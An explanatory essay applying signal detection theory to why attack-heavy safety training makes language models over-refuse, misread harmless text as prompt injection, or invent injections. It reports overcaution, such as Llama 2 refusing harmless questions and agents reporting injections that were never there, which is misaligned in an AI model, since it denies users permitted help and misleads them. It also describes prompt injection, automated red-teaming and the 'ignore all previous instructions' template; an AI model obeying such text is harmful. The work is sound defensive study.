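# Why safety training on attack-heavy data makes models imagine attacks that are not there

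## What counts as an attack that is not there

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns learned from an enormous amount of existing writing. Chatbots run on these models, and so do agents, which can also use tools to read email, open web pages, edit files and run commands on someone's behalf. An attack is an attempt to misuse a model through the input it is given. For example, a user may ask for help with a crime, or a stranger may hide instructions in a web page or email, hoping an agent will obey them. Security researchers call the second kind of attack *prompt injection*.

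Training models to refuse or ignore attacks has the side effect of causing false alarms, in which a model refuses, flags or reports an attack when there is none. There are three kinds of false alarm, and they need separate names because they may have different causes.

A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program. A model that refuses because of the word "kill" is *over-refusing*, which means treating a harmless request as a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs this phrase with "kill a person" to check whether models can tell the two apart. The test has 250 harmless questions that use alarming words and 200 harmful counterparts. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation), refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6% in part.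 When asked where to buy a can of coke, it replied that this was harmful and illegal.

Newer models now rarely fail XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models in August 2026 and found refusal rates of 0.4 to 2.8% on XSTest, but 15.2 to 45.2% on a harder set called FalseReject. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, kept a question only if at least one model in a pool refused it, so the higher rates are for questions selected because they trigger refusals, which ordinary users may seldom ask.

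A *misread attack* happens when a model takes harmless text in its input for an attack. For example, a developer who wants an agent to answer in French might put that instruction into a tool result, the text that a tool returns to the model. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, advises against this because instructions there "may be ignored or flagged as a potential injection". The model's mistake is understandable in this case, since the text is an instruction in a place where instructions are suspect. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) likewise traces most of one defence's false alarms to text that sounds like instructions, such as technical documentation about system commands. Other misreadings are harder to excuse. In tests for *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a detector called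 ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents. None of the flagged outputs contained instructions, and a typical one was a password confirmation.

The third kind is the *invented attack*, in which the model reports an attack that was never in its input. madewithlove's *My email agent invented a prompt injection then fell for it* describes an agent that sorted its owner's email and alerted him to a message he could not find. He found in the log that the body of a real email had been cut off and that the model had written a replacement containing a prompt injection.

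Invented attacks differ in kind from the other two. Anyone can reread the question about Python or the password confirmation and look for what made the model suspicious, but an invented attack has no text to reread. The model fails twice, first by producing text that nobody supplied and then by treating that text as something it has read. Excessive suspicion could explain why a model condemns an innocent sentence, but not where an invented sentence came from. In the email case, the invented message even named one of the owner's real projects, which appeared nowhere in the actual email. This suggests that the model did not simply garble what it read.

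### How models learn to refuse

Developers usually combine several forms of safety training. The simplest is fine-tuning on example refusals. People or other models write pairs of prompts and good replies, with refusals as the good replies to harmful prompts. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that each good reply becomes more probable after its prompt. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, a dataset of this kind for models that take images as well as text. It has 977 harmful images with one prompt each, and 1,023 harmless images with two prompts each, one safe and one unsafe. Of the resulting 3,000 or so pairs, 2,000 are unsafe, or about two thirds. The researchers recommend adding some ordinary helpful examples, because training on VLGuard alone could make a model refuse too much.

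In preference training, people or models compare two replies to the same prompt, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement training, the model acts, its results are scored, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Anthropic uses reinforcement training to harden its browser agent, putting injections into simulated web pages and rewarding the model for identifying them and refusing to comply. Its description doesn't mention a reward for correctly treating a clean page as safe, though other parts of the training may well supply one.

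Filter models are separate classifiers, often small and light on compute, that label an input before or while the main model handles it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a fast filter screens every tool output and passes whatever it flags to a slower check that uses more compute. A filter's block and the main model's refusal can look alike to a user, but Jordan logged them separately, partly because they come from different training data and partly because no change in the conversation can lift a filter's block.

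All of these methods need attacks to learn from, and the world does not supply them at a useful rate. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. At that rate a developer would have to read some 124 million pages to collect a thousand pages with an injection. They would also be monotonous, since 54 templates, most of them variations on "ignore all previous instructions", account for 95% of the injections in the study. (The search relied on known phrases, so the true rate is higher, and nobody's agent reads the web at random. Still, it would take a very large correction to make injections common.)

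So developers manufacture attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a method that uses a second language model as the attacker. The attacker proposes an injection, receives a record of how the browser agent would react in a simulator, revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI then retrains the agent, giving priority to attacks that still succeed. The stated purpose is to find such attacks before criminals do, and how often attacks occur naturally doesn't matter for that purpose. But attacks are far more frequent in the resulting data than in real use, and they are also harder and more varied than the ones on the open web. An explanation of imagined attacks that appeals only to frequency has to account for this difference in difficulty and variety.

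### Counting the errors

Every input is either an attack or harmless, and the model either flags (or refuses) it or lets it pass. Suppose 1,000 inputs reach a model and 10 of them are attacks.

| | Flagged or refused | Let pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 9 hits | 1 miss | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 false alarms | 891 correct passes | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The *hit rate* is the share of attacks that the model flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. *Prevalence*, also called the base rate, is the share of inputs that are attacks, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 9 of 108, or one in twelve, so eleven of every twelve flags are false even though the model catches 90% of attacks.

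If the same detector is now given 500 attacks and 500 harmless inputs, it produces 450 hits and 50 false alarms, so its precision is 90%. The precision changed only because the mixture did. This is why a detector needs a very low false alarm rate to be usable on real traffic, as *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* points out. Published precision figures also depend on the mixture of inputs tested. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) counts refusals of harmful requests as hits and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms, then combines precision and hit rate into a single score. Its test set joins 500 harmless questions to a standard collection of harmful ones, and the precision in the score is specific to that mixture.

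Low precision therefore does not show what training did to a model. If attacks are rare enough, any detector with a false alarm rate above zero will have low precision. The claim that attack-heavy training makes models too suspicious is stronger, because it requires the false alarm rate itself to be higher than it would have been after training on a more realistic mixture.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer picks signals out of noise, separates two possible causes of a high false-alarm rate. *Sensitivity* is how well a detector distinguishes attacks from harmless inputs, and the *criterion* is how much evidence it requires before it flags an input. Poor sensitivity means fewer hits (attacks flagged) and more false alarms (harmless inputs flagged), while a lower criterion increases both. In language models, hits and false alarms do tend to rise together. On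 XSTest, Llama 2 refused many harmless questions and fully complied with none of the 200 harmful ones, while a Mistral model without any safety prompt fully refused 0.8% of the harmless questions and only 23.5% of the harmful ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal across 32 models. Anthropic reported that, on test cases about cyber attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. These results fit a criterion that differs from model to model, but they don't show what set it.

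### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis that training frequency sets it runs as follows.

1. Attacks make up a large share of the examples in safety training.
2. The model absorbs that share, so that it in effect treats attacks as about as likely in use as they were in training.
3. Attacks are rare in use.
4. The model therefore flags inputs on weaker evidence than the real rate of attacks would justify, and it flags too much.

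Premise 3 is well supported for web pages. Premise 1 is true of sets like VLGuard taken alone, but developers often mix safety examples into a much larger body of ordinary training data, and attacks may be scarce across the whole. The share of attacks among situations similar to the one at hand may matter more. If nearly every training example in which an agent opens a stranger's email contains an injection, the overall share hardly matters. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is an empirical claim about what networks learn and carry over into use. Even if all three premises are granted, the "too much" in the conclusion depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

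We can call this explanation *absorbed prevalence*. If it is right, changing the proportion of attacks in training while keeping the same attacks and harmless examples should change the false alarm rate, even for inputs with nothing alarming in them.

A rival explanation is that models learn *shortcut cues*, surface features that went with attacks in training and now trigger refusal on their own. Röttger and colleagues favour this explanation. They suspect that words like "killing" occurred mostly in harmful prompts in Llama 2's safety training, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data. For prompt injection, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) attributes the problem to training sets whose attacks appear late in the prompt, contain particular strings or cover only a few topics. Cues can also be something other than wording. *Prompt-Injection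 Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports that statistics about the conversation alone, mostly position, separate attacks from harmless moments with a score of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Shortcut cues and absorbed prevalence are more alike than they look, because a model that relies on a cue has also learned a frequency, such as the share of attacks among inputs that contain the word "kill". But the two explanations predict different remedies. If cues are to blame, harmless examples that contain the cue should help and other harmless examples should do little. If absorbed prevalence is to blame, any realistic harmless example should help.

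A model may also raise false alarms because training penalizes misses more heavily, even if its expectations about attacks are accurate. A model that had learned exactly how rare attacks are would still flag freely if the penalty for a miss were a hundred times that for a false alarm. Developers may want this. Röttger and colleagues consider some over-refusal acceptable in exchange for a much safer model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on two of Anthropic's models, acknowledges that the vast majority of requests are not malicious but still finds the company's priority on avoiding misses understandable. If this explanation is right, changing the penalties should change how often false alarms occur, while retraining on a realistic mixture of requests with the same penalties would leave many of them in place.

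The fourth candidate, *gap-filling steered by warnings in the context*, explains better than the other three why a model would write an attack itself. A language model continues text, so when an expected input is missing it may produce a plausible substitute, and if its instructions are full of warnings about injections, that substitute could be an injection. therealjhuber, in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, suspects this happened with a coding agent that reported an injection nobody could find and whose operating manual was full of language about defending against them. Warnings can raise false alarms without any retraining. When Röttger and colleagues put a safety prompt in front of the Mistral model, full refusals of harmless questions rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. However, that experiment gave the model real questions, so it did not test whether warnings affect how a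 model fills in missing input.

The owner of the email agent also suspected the warnings, but he proposed a version of absorbed prevalence as well. A model that fills a gap with a likely email should write a newsletter or a receipt, but this one wrote an injection. Injections are very rare in real inboxes but may be common in training data about agents that read email. He could not prove this explanation because the log did not include the model's reasoning. One way to test it would be to remove the warnings and leave the gap. If the model still filled the gap with attacks, training would be the more likely source.

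## What detection theory predicts from attack-heavy training

Signal detection theory began with radar, where an operator had to decide whether a faint mark on a noisy screen was an aircraft. David Green and John Swets's 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, made it a standard tool of psychology. For any given attack rate, the theory gives the threshold that does the least harm. It therefore also gives the extra harm from setting a threshold for one attack rate and using it at another, as a model would if it had absorbed the attack rate of its training data.

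### Sensitivity and threshold

In detection theory, a detector reduces every input to one number, x, the strength of the evidence that the input is an attack. Harmless inputs get a range of scores because some contain alarming words or stray instructions, and attacks get a range because some are well disguised. The simplest version of the theory assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide. If the harmless curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the centre of the attack curve is at d' (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures the detector's sensitivity. The curves coincide when d' is 0, so the detector can only guess, and they overlap only in their tails when d' is 3.

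The detector flags whatever scores above its threshold. The hit rate, H, is the part of the attack curve above the threshold, and the false alarm rate, F, is the part of the harmless curve above it. An outsider can't see x but can measure both rates, and that is enough to work out the rest. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, a paper on decision-making in anxiety and depression, give the standard formulas:

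d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.933) is 1.5. The criterion, c, is the signed distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. A negative c means the detector flags on less evidence than a neutral one would. For example, a detector with a hit rate of 93.3% and a false alarm rate of 6.7% has d' = 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 and c = 0.

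To find the best threshold, consider an input that sits exactly on it. Flagging this input risks a false alarm and letting it pass risks a miss, and at the best threshold the two risks, each weighted by its cost, are equal. This happens where the likelihood ratio (how many times more common the score is among attacks than among harmless inputs) equals

β = (harmless share / attack share) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

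For two equally wide bell curves, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d'x − d'²/2. Setting this equal to ln(β) and solving for x gives the best threshold:

x\* = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'

The first term is the midpoint. The second is the best value of c, and it moves the threshold to suit the prevalence and how serious each kind of error is. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) derive the same rule in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* and warn that a threshold is optimal only for a stated goal.

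### One detector at two attack rates

If a detector with d' = 3 is trained on data that are half attacks, and both kinds of error count equally, then β is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best threshold is 1.5. At that threshold, the detector catches 93% of attacks and flags 6.7% of harmless inputs.

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a million inputs contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless inputs. The same detector catches 933 of the attacks and flags about 66,700 of the harmless inputs. That is about 72 false alarms for every attack it catches, a precision of 1.4%.

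If misses and false alarms are still equally bad, β at this prevalence is 999 and the best threshold is 3.80. The false alarm rate falls to 0.007%, but the hit rate falls to 21%. Although it misses most attacks, the detector makes only about 860 errors per million inputs, against 66,800 at the old threshold. A detector that never flagged anything would make 1,000, so when attacks are this rare and both errors are equally bad, even the best threshold is only slightly better than no detection.

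Few developers would treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A miss might let an injection send someone's private files to a stranger, while a false alarm may waste a minute. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 2.27, which gives a false alarm rate of 1.2% and a hit rate of 77%.

| Threshold | Best when | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Precision at 1 attack in 1,000 |
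|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | half of inputs are attacks, equal costs | 93% | 6.7% | 66,700 | 1.4% |
| 3.80 | 1 in 1,000 is an attack, equal costs | 21% | 0.007% | 72 | 75% |
| 2.27 | 1 in 1,000 is an attack, a miss costs 100 times as much | 77% | 1.2% | 11,700 | 6% |

If each miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the errors on a million inputs are equivalent to about 35,000 false alarms at the best threshold, 73,000 at the training threshold and 79,000 at the threshold that minimises the number of errors. A developer who corrected for prevalence but not for the greater harm of misses would therefore do slightly worse than one who corrected nothing.

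### Base rates in practice

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagines a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches both intrusions and falsely flags about 1 in 100,000 harmless events, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are real. If it falsely flags 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson expects people to stop caring about the alarms by that point.

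The hit rate matters much less. At the stricter setting of one false alarm in 100,000, cutting the hit rate from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. On the bell-curve model, catching 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate takes a d' of about 4.8, and a detector with d' = 3 would catch only 10%. Axelsson assumed his attack rate rather than measuring it. When he compared his requirement with published tests, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

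Tests of today's detectors mostly leave this problem out. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share. They then tested their own detector, which had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The bell-curve model's prediction is close to the measured precision. An AUROC of 0.879 corresponds to a d' of about 1.65, and the predicted precision is 0.073 if the detector catches 80% of attacks, the rate the researchers used to set its threshold on the training data.

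A common remedy is to report the hit rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* does. This is a fairer test than a balanced one, but when only one input in 1,000 is an attack, even a perfect hit rate at that setting gives a precision of only 9%.

Language models that serve as judges also lose precision when what they are looking for is rare. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, asked models to find covert manipulation in other models' replies, such as invented expertise or emotional pressure. One of their ten categories, "safetyism", is needless refusal and moralising. They measured hit and false alarm rates on replies that were about half manipulative, then used Bayes' rule to calculate precision, the share of flagged replies that are real cases, at lower prevalence. Given a description of safetyism, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the cases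 and flagged 24% of the clean replies, for a precision of 82% on the balanced test. The same two rates give a precision of 18% when one reply in 20 is a case, and 0.4% when one in 1,000 is.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict an unethical action before it happens. It assumes a prevalence of 8% and requires a precision of at least 70% with no more than a quarter of cases missed. None of the models tested met both requirements. Meeting both takes a d' of about 2.6, less than GPT-4.1 reached on safetyism, so the models' failure on *PreAct-Bench* was partly due to insufficient sensitivity.

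### Expected attacks and costly misses

The formulas also show how judges differ. On safetyism, GPT-4.1 has a d' of 3.1 and a criterion of −0.84. The later GPT-5.4 caught 97% of cases and flagged 9.7% of clean replies, which gives a d' of 3.2 and a criterion of −0.30. GPT-5.4 is hardly better at telling cases from clean replies, but it requires more evidence before flagging a reply.

The contrast is sharper when the judges have to look for manipulation in general, without a description of the category. Averaged over the ten categories, OpenAI's o3 caught 48% of the manipulative replies and flagged 3% of the clean ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 caught 98% and flagged 66%. Srivastav and colleagues describe these as opposite weaknesses. Converted into the terms of the theory, the two models have similar sensitivity, about 1.8 and 1.6, and criteria at opposite ends, about +1.0 and −1.2.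 (Averaging over categories makes these figures rough.)

Prevalence and the harm of errors enter β as a product, so ln(β) is the sum of one term for each. Locke and Robinson describe their effects on the best criterion as additive. Either term could produce any shift that the other produces, so we can't conclude from the numbers that Claude Opus 4 had learned to expect manipulation everywhere.

For the detector with d' = 3, if one input in 1,000 is an attack and a miss counts 999 times as much as a false alarm, β is exactly 1 and the best threshold is 1.5. Training on half attacks, with both errors weighted equally, produced the same threshold. The detector trained that way greatly overestimates how common attacks are, while this one uses the correct rate but weights misses much more heavily. They flag the same inputs and make the same errors, so a test that records only what they flag cannot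 distinguish them.

Even a carefully measured low criterion does not favour the explanation that a model absorbed the high rate of attacks in its training data over the explanation that training punished misses more heavily. For the judges, it could also mean that two models disagree about what counts as manipulation. An experimenter can separate the effects of prevalence and penalties only by changing one while holding the other fixed, or by measuring something other than the decision. People shift their thresholds with both prevalence and reward, usually by less than is optimal under the theory, but experimenters can at least tell them what the rewards are.

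### How training passes on the attack rate

A detector's estimate of the probability of an attack should depend on how common attacks are, not on how harmful each kind of error is, so it seems to offer a way to separate the two. Many classifiers produce such an estimate, and the way they learn it explains how they could absorb the prevalence of attacks in their training data.

The usual training objective is cross-entropy, which penalises the classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Suppose that among training inputs with evidence x, a share q are attacks, and the classifier gives them all the attack probability p. Its average penalty is

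−q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and this is smallest when p = q. A classifier that trains to the optimum therefore outputs the share of attacks among similar *training* inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack are the likelihood ratio times the odds before seeing the evidence, or in logarithms:

log-odds of attack = log likelihood ratio + log-odds of attack in the training mixture

For d' = 3, the log likelihood ratio is 3x − 4.5. To get the log odds of an attack, a classifier adds the log prior odds from its training data. If half the training examples are attacks, it adds ln(1) = 0. If one in 1,000 is an attack, it adds ln(1/999), or −6.9, for a total of 3x − 11.4. When one input in 1,000 is an attack in deployment, the classifier trained on half attacks therefore overestimates the log odds by 6.9 on every input. It has correctly learned how attacks differ from harmless text, so anyone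 who knew the prevalence of attacks in training and deployment could subtract the excess.

The classifier greatly overestimates the probability of an attack. At a score of 1.5, it outputs 50% when the true probability in use is 0.1%. At 3.80, it outputs 99.9% when the true probability is 50%. Between these scores, it rates every input as more likely an attack, though each is more likely harmless. Out of a million inputs, about 67,400 would fall in this range, and 99% of those would be harmless.

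The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that learns from example refusals. Cross-entropy training moves the chatbot's probability of starting a reply with a refusal towards the share of refusals among similar training examples. In VLGuard, about two thirds of the training pairs are unsafe. If a chatbot with d' = 3 learned only from a set like this and refused whenever a refusal was the more likely way to start, its threshold would be 1.27 and it would refuse 10% of harmless requests.

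The penalty for missing an attack can also affect the classifier's probability estimate. Developers sometimes make a classifier more cautious by counting each attack example several times in the training loss. Counting every attack ten times has the same effect on the optimum as collecting ten times as many attacks, and both raise the output log-odds by ln(10), or about 2.3. A reported probability therefore reflects expectation alone only if the developer trained without this extra weighting, and outsiders rarely know whether they did.

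### Attack rates within a context

Because q is a share among *similar* inputs, the formula also applies within any context that the classifier can recognise, such as emails from strangers:

log-odds of attack in a context = log likelihood ratio there + log-odds of attack there in training

Attacks can be overrepresented in one context even when their overall share of the training set, say 1,000 in 100,000 examples, looks fairly realistic. If all 1,000 attacks arrive in strangers' emails, and the set has only 50 harmless emails from strangers, attacks outnumber harmless examples 20 to 1 in that context. A detector with d' = 3 that treats misses and false alarms as equally bad then has a threshold of 0.50 for strangers' emails and flags 31% of the harmless ones. If one in 1,000 emails from strangers is an attack in real use, the log-odds of an attack are 9.9 higher in training than in use,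 a larger excess than a balanced training set would produce.

Adding 900,000 ordinary conversations would lower the overall share of attacks to 0.1%, the same as in real use, but the false alarm rate for strangers' emails would stay at 31%. Adding 950 harmless emails from strangers would lower that false alarm rate to 6.7%. So if diluting the attacks with unrelated material doesn't reduce false alarms, that doesn't refute absorbed prevalence, because the model may have learned a separate attack rate for each context.

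Srivastav and colleagues built something close to this situation when they tested simple classifiers as an alternative to language-model judges. For safetyism, or needless caution, the training replies were overcautious when the question was about pizza and normal otherwise. The classifiers did very well on new replies of the same kind. On questions about another topic, they often raised false alarms on normal replies and tended to miss overcautious ones. The topic perfectly predicted the label in the training data, so a classifier could fit that data perfectly without learning what excessive caution looks like.

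In the formula, a shortcut cue is a very narrow context. Counting it as evidence or as part of the starting odds gives the same sum. The two explanations differ in the breadth of the contexts that a model distinguishes, and absorbed prevalence requires broad ones.

### Text that the model writes itself

A detector scores an input, but there is no input to score when a model invents an attack. Detection theory can still help explain invented attacks, because language models also learn to write by minimising cross-entropy, one token at a time. A well-trained model gives each continuation roughly the probability it had in similar training contexts.

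Suppose a model is told that a stranger has sent an email, but the body is missing. It has no evidence about this email, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model's guess depends only on the starting odds. If attacks outnumbered harmless emails 20 to 1 in comparable training contexts, a model that fills the gap should write an attack about 95% of the time. If it had instead learned the rate of attacks in a real inbox, it would almost always write a harmless email. A garbled or truncated email supplies some evidence, and the more of the real text the model has, the less the starting odds matter.

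A low sampling temperature can exaggerate the tendency. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours more likely words, and a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between any two words. If one early word determines whether the email turns into an attack, odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the attack become 400 to 1.

Making a model less ready to flag attacks should do little to stop it from flagging attacks it has invented. Once the model has written an obvious injection, the text scores so high that any sensible threshold would flag it. The model's only mistake was writing the injection. Cacioli (2026) found a related problem in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, which used 168,000 trials to test whether changing the temperature of three small models answering factual questions would act like moving a threshold and leave sensitivity unchanged. It did not, partly because the models gave different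 answers at different temperatures and so were no longer judging the same material. Signal detection theory assumes that the input stays the same when the threshold moves, and that assumption fails when a model reads its own writing.

If system prompts full of warnings about injections mostly came with injections in training, the model should treat such a prompt as a sign of a high attack rate and be more likely to fill gaps with attacks. The fourth explanation, gap-filling steered by warnings, would then be a special case of absorbed prevalence. But a warning can also raise the probability of an injection just by mentioning the subject, as a passage about penguins makes another mention of penguins more likely.

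A serious objection to the whole extension is that, in safety fine-tuning, developers commonly apply the penalty only to the model's own replies and not to the emails or web pages it reads. A model trained this way gets no direct practice at writing injections, however many it sees. What it writes in place of a missing email would depend mainly on its earlier training on ordinary text, where injections are rare. Attack-heavy fine-tuning could still have an indirect effect, for instance by teaching the model to mention an injection in its reply, after which it makes up the details. In that case, false reports of attacks would be more likely than full fabricated emails.

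### Where the predictions may fail

Prevalence should matter less the better a detector is, because the correction ln(β)/d' shrinks as d' grows. At d' = 6, a threshold set for data that is half attacks gives a false alarm rate of only 0.13%. The best threshold for one attack in 1,000 lowers that rate to 0.002% and still catches 97% of attacks. Prevalence alone therefore cannot make a detector this good refuse a large share of plainly innocent requests. If a model that reliably recognises attacks refuses a question about a can of coke, it has probably misjudged the evidence, which fits better with the model having learned a shortcut cue.

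Very good separation also undermines the account of training. If a network can separate every attack in its training data from every benign example, the share of attacks at any given score is either 0 or 1 whatever the mixture, so the ideal output doesn't depend on the training prevalence. The network's output on an unfamiliar input that falls between the two groups depends on how it interpolates, which cross-entropy alone doesn't determine. Large networks often fit their training data this well, so it isn't clear that they absorb prevalence the way the formula describes.

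In reinforcement training, an agent that is rewarded for each correct action does not need to estimate a probability. It only needs to find the threshold that maximizes its reward. That threshold depends on β, which already multiplies prevalence and reward together, so doubling the number of attacks has the same effect on expected reward as doubling the reward for catching one. If clean pages never appear in training, or if flagging them carries no penalty, the best policy is to flag everything. Such an agent could be far too suspicious in use and contain no estimate of the attack rate for a developer to correct.

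Even when a classifier outputs probabilities, they may not be reliable. The usual check is whether they are calibrated, meaning that, say, 10% of the inputs that score 0.1 are attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows that this check becomes less informative as attacks become rarer, because harmless inputs with low scores far outnumber the attacks that also received low scores. A detector can therefore pass the overall check and be badly wrong on the attacks.

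The theory also assumes that harmless inputs in use resemble those in training. This is half of the prior-shift assumption, which is that only the proportions of attacks and harmless inputs change. When Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied only how many of the harmless sessions looked like attacks, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found false alarms that no threshold could fix. They trained three kinds of injection detector and tried every threshold on harmless prompts from public collections, all on topics close to security. None of the detectors could keep false alarms on these prompts to 10% and still score well overall, and the lowest rate any of them reached averaged about 23%. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar lookalikes but left most of those on the public prompts.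 If the only problem were that the detectors had absorbed the attack rate in their training data, raising the threshold would have been enough. Shire and Kim suspect that the features the detectors learned are also at fault. However, they chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, and ordinary traffic would contain fewer such prompts.

The assumption of equally wide curves is doubtful too. Cacioli found unequal widths in all 42 conditions he tested, with the evidence for correct answers more spread out than the evidence for wrong ones. His models judged answers, not attacks, but attacks may well vary more than harmless text does. Suppose the attack curve is one and a half times as wide as the harmless one, with its centre still at 3. Moving the threshold from 1.5 to 3.8 then raises d', as calculated from hits and false alarms, from 2.5 to 3.3, even though the detector is no better at telling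 attacks from harmless text. Researchers who compare two models at a single threshold each could therefore mistake a difference in criterion for a difference in sensitivity.

Finally, attackers respond to thresholds, so the attack rate and the look of attacks depend partly on the defence. The formula treats both as fixed. Suppose a developer raises the threshold from 1.5 to 2.27 because attacks are rare, and attackers then learn to disguise their attacks, lowering the average score from 3 to 2. The hit rate is then 39% instead of the predicted 77%, and the greater success may attract more attackers. At the old threshold, the hit rate for the disguised attacks would have been 69%. Axelsson expected intruders to vary their techniques once they could study a commercial detector. Yet only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included attackers who adapt. A developer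 who expects attackers to adapt has a reason to keep the threshold lower than the current attack rate alone would justify.

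## Experiments with human screeners and watchers

If the absorbed-prevalence explanation is right, a detector that learns where attacks are common will keep a low criterion for reporting them where they are rare. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people do the same with guns, tumours and faint signals. They can show people the same images in different proportions and choose whether to tell them when they are wrong. Nobody can vary the training of a finished language model in this way.

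### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, radar operators on long patrols missed signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test of the problem and published his results in 1948. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in small, regular steps and occasionally took a double step. Volunteers watched it for two hours and reported the double steps. They missed more of them after the first half hour, a decline in detection that psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*.

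Psychologists still disagree about whether the watchers' sensitivity falls or their criterion rises. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that sensitivity falls when events come quickly and watchers must compare each one with a remembered standard. In 2016, David Thomson and colleagues questioned the evidence for such losses.

People on watch raise so few false alarms that d' is hard to measure. Suppose a watcher with a true d' of 3 sees 100 non-signals in each half of a session and raises no false alarms. Researchers can't calculate d' from a rate of zero, so they often count half a false alarm instead, which gives a rate of 0.5%. If the watcher's threshold rises from 2.5 to 3 between the two halves, the hit rate falls from 69% to 50%. The calculated d' then falls from 3.1 to 2.6, although the watcher can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

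Practice also affects the decline. In the 1960s, Peter Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley had some watchers practise with frequent signals and others with rare ones. In a later watch with rare signals, the first group showed a steeper decline, apparently because they started out expecting too many signals. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that this early work found that signal frequency changed only the criterion. Szalma (1997) noted that nobody had yet used d' and c to study how training with feedback affects a later watch.

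### Searching for rare targets

Vigilance tests use signals that come and go, but airport screeners and radiologists look at images that stay in view until the viewer moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out. People still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an artificial baggage search in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later demonstrations with letters, road hazards and mammograms.

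A higher criterion is only one possible reason for these misses. People also give up sooner when they rarely find anything. In easy searches they may press the "absent" key out of habit, and the extra misses disappear if they can correct themselves. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting people correct themselves fails in harder searches. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people's attention drifts when targets are rare.

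False alarms at high prevalence are better evidence of a changed criterion, since someone who daydreams or gives up early is unlikely to report a gun that isn't there. Overcautious models also make this error. In a 2010 study by Wolfe and Michael Van Wert, about two dozen people looked for weapons in simulated baggage, as Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* reported. People raised more false alarms when 98% of the bags contained a weapon than when half did. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. The criterion followed with a lag, while d' did not change. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, says the lag suggests that people based their criterion on the last two or three dozen trials.

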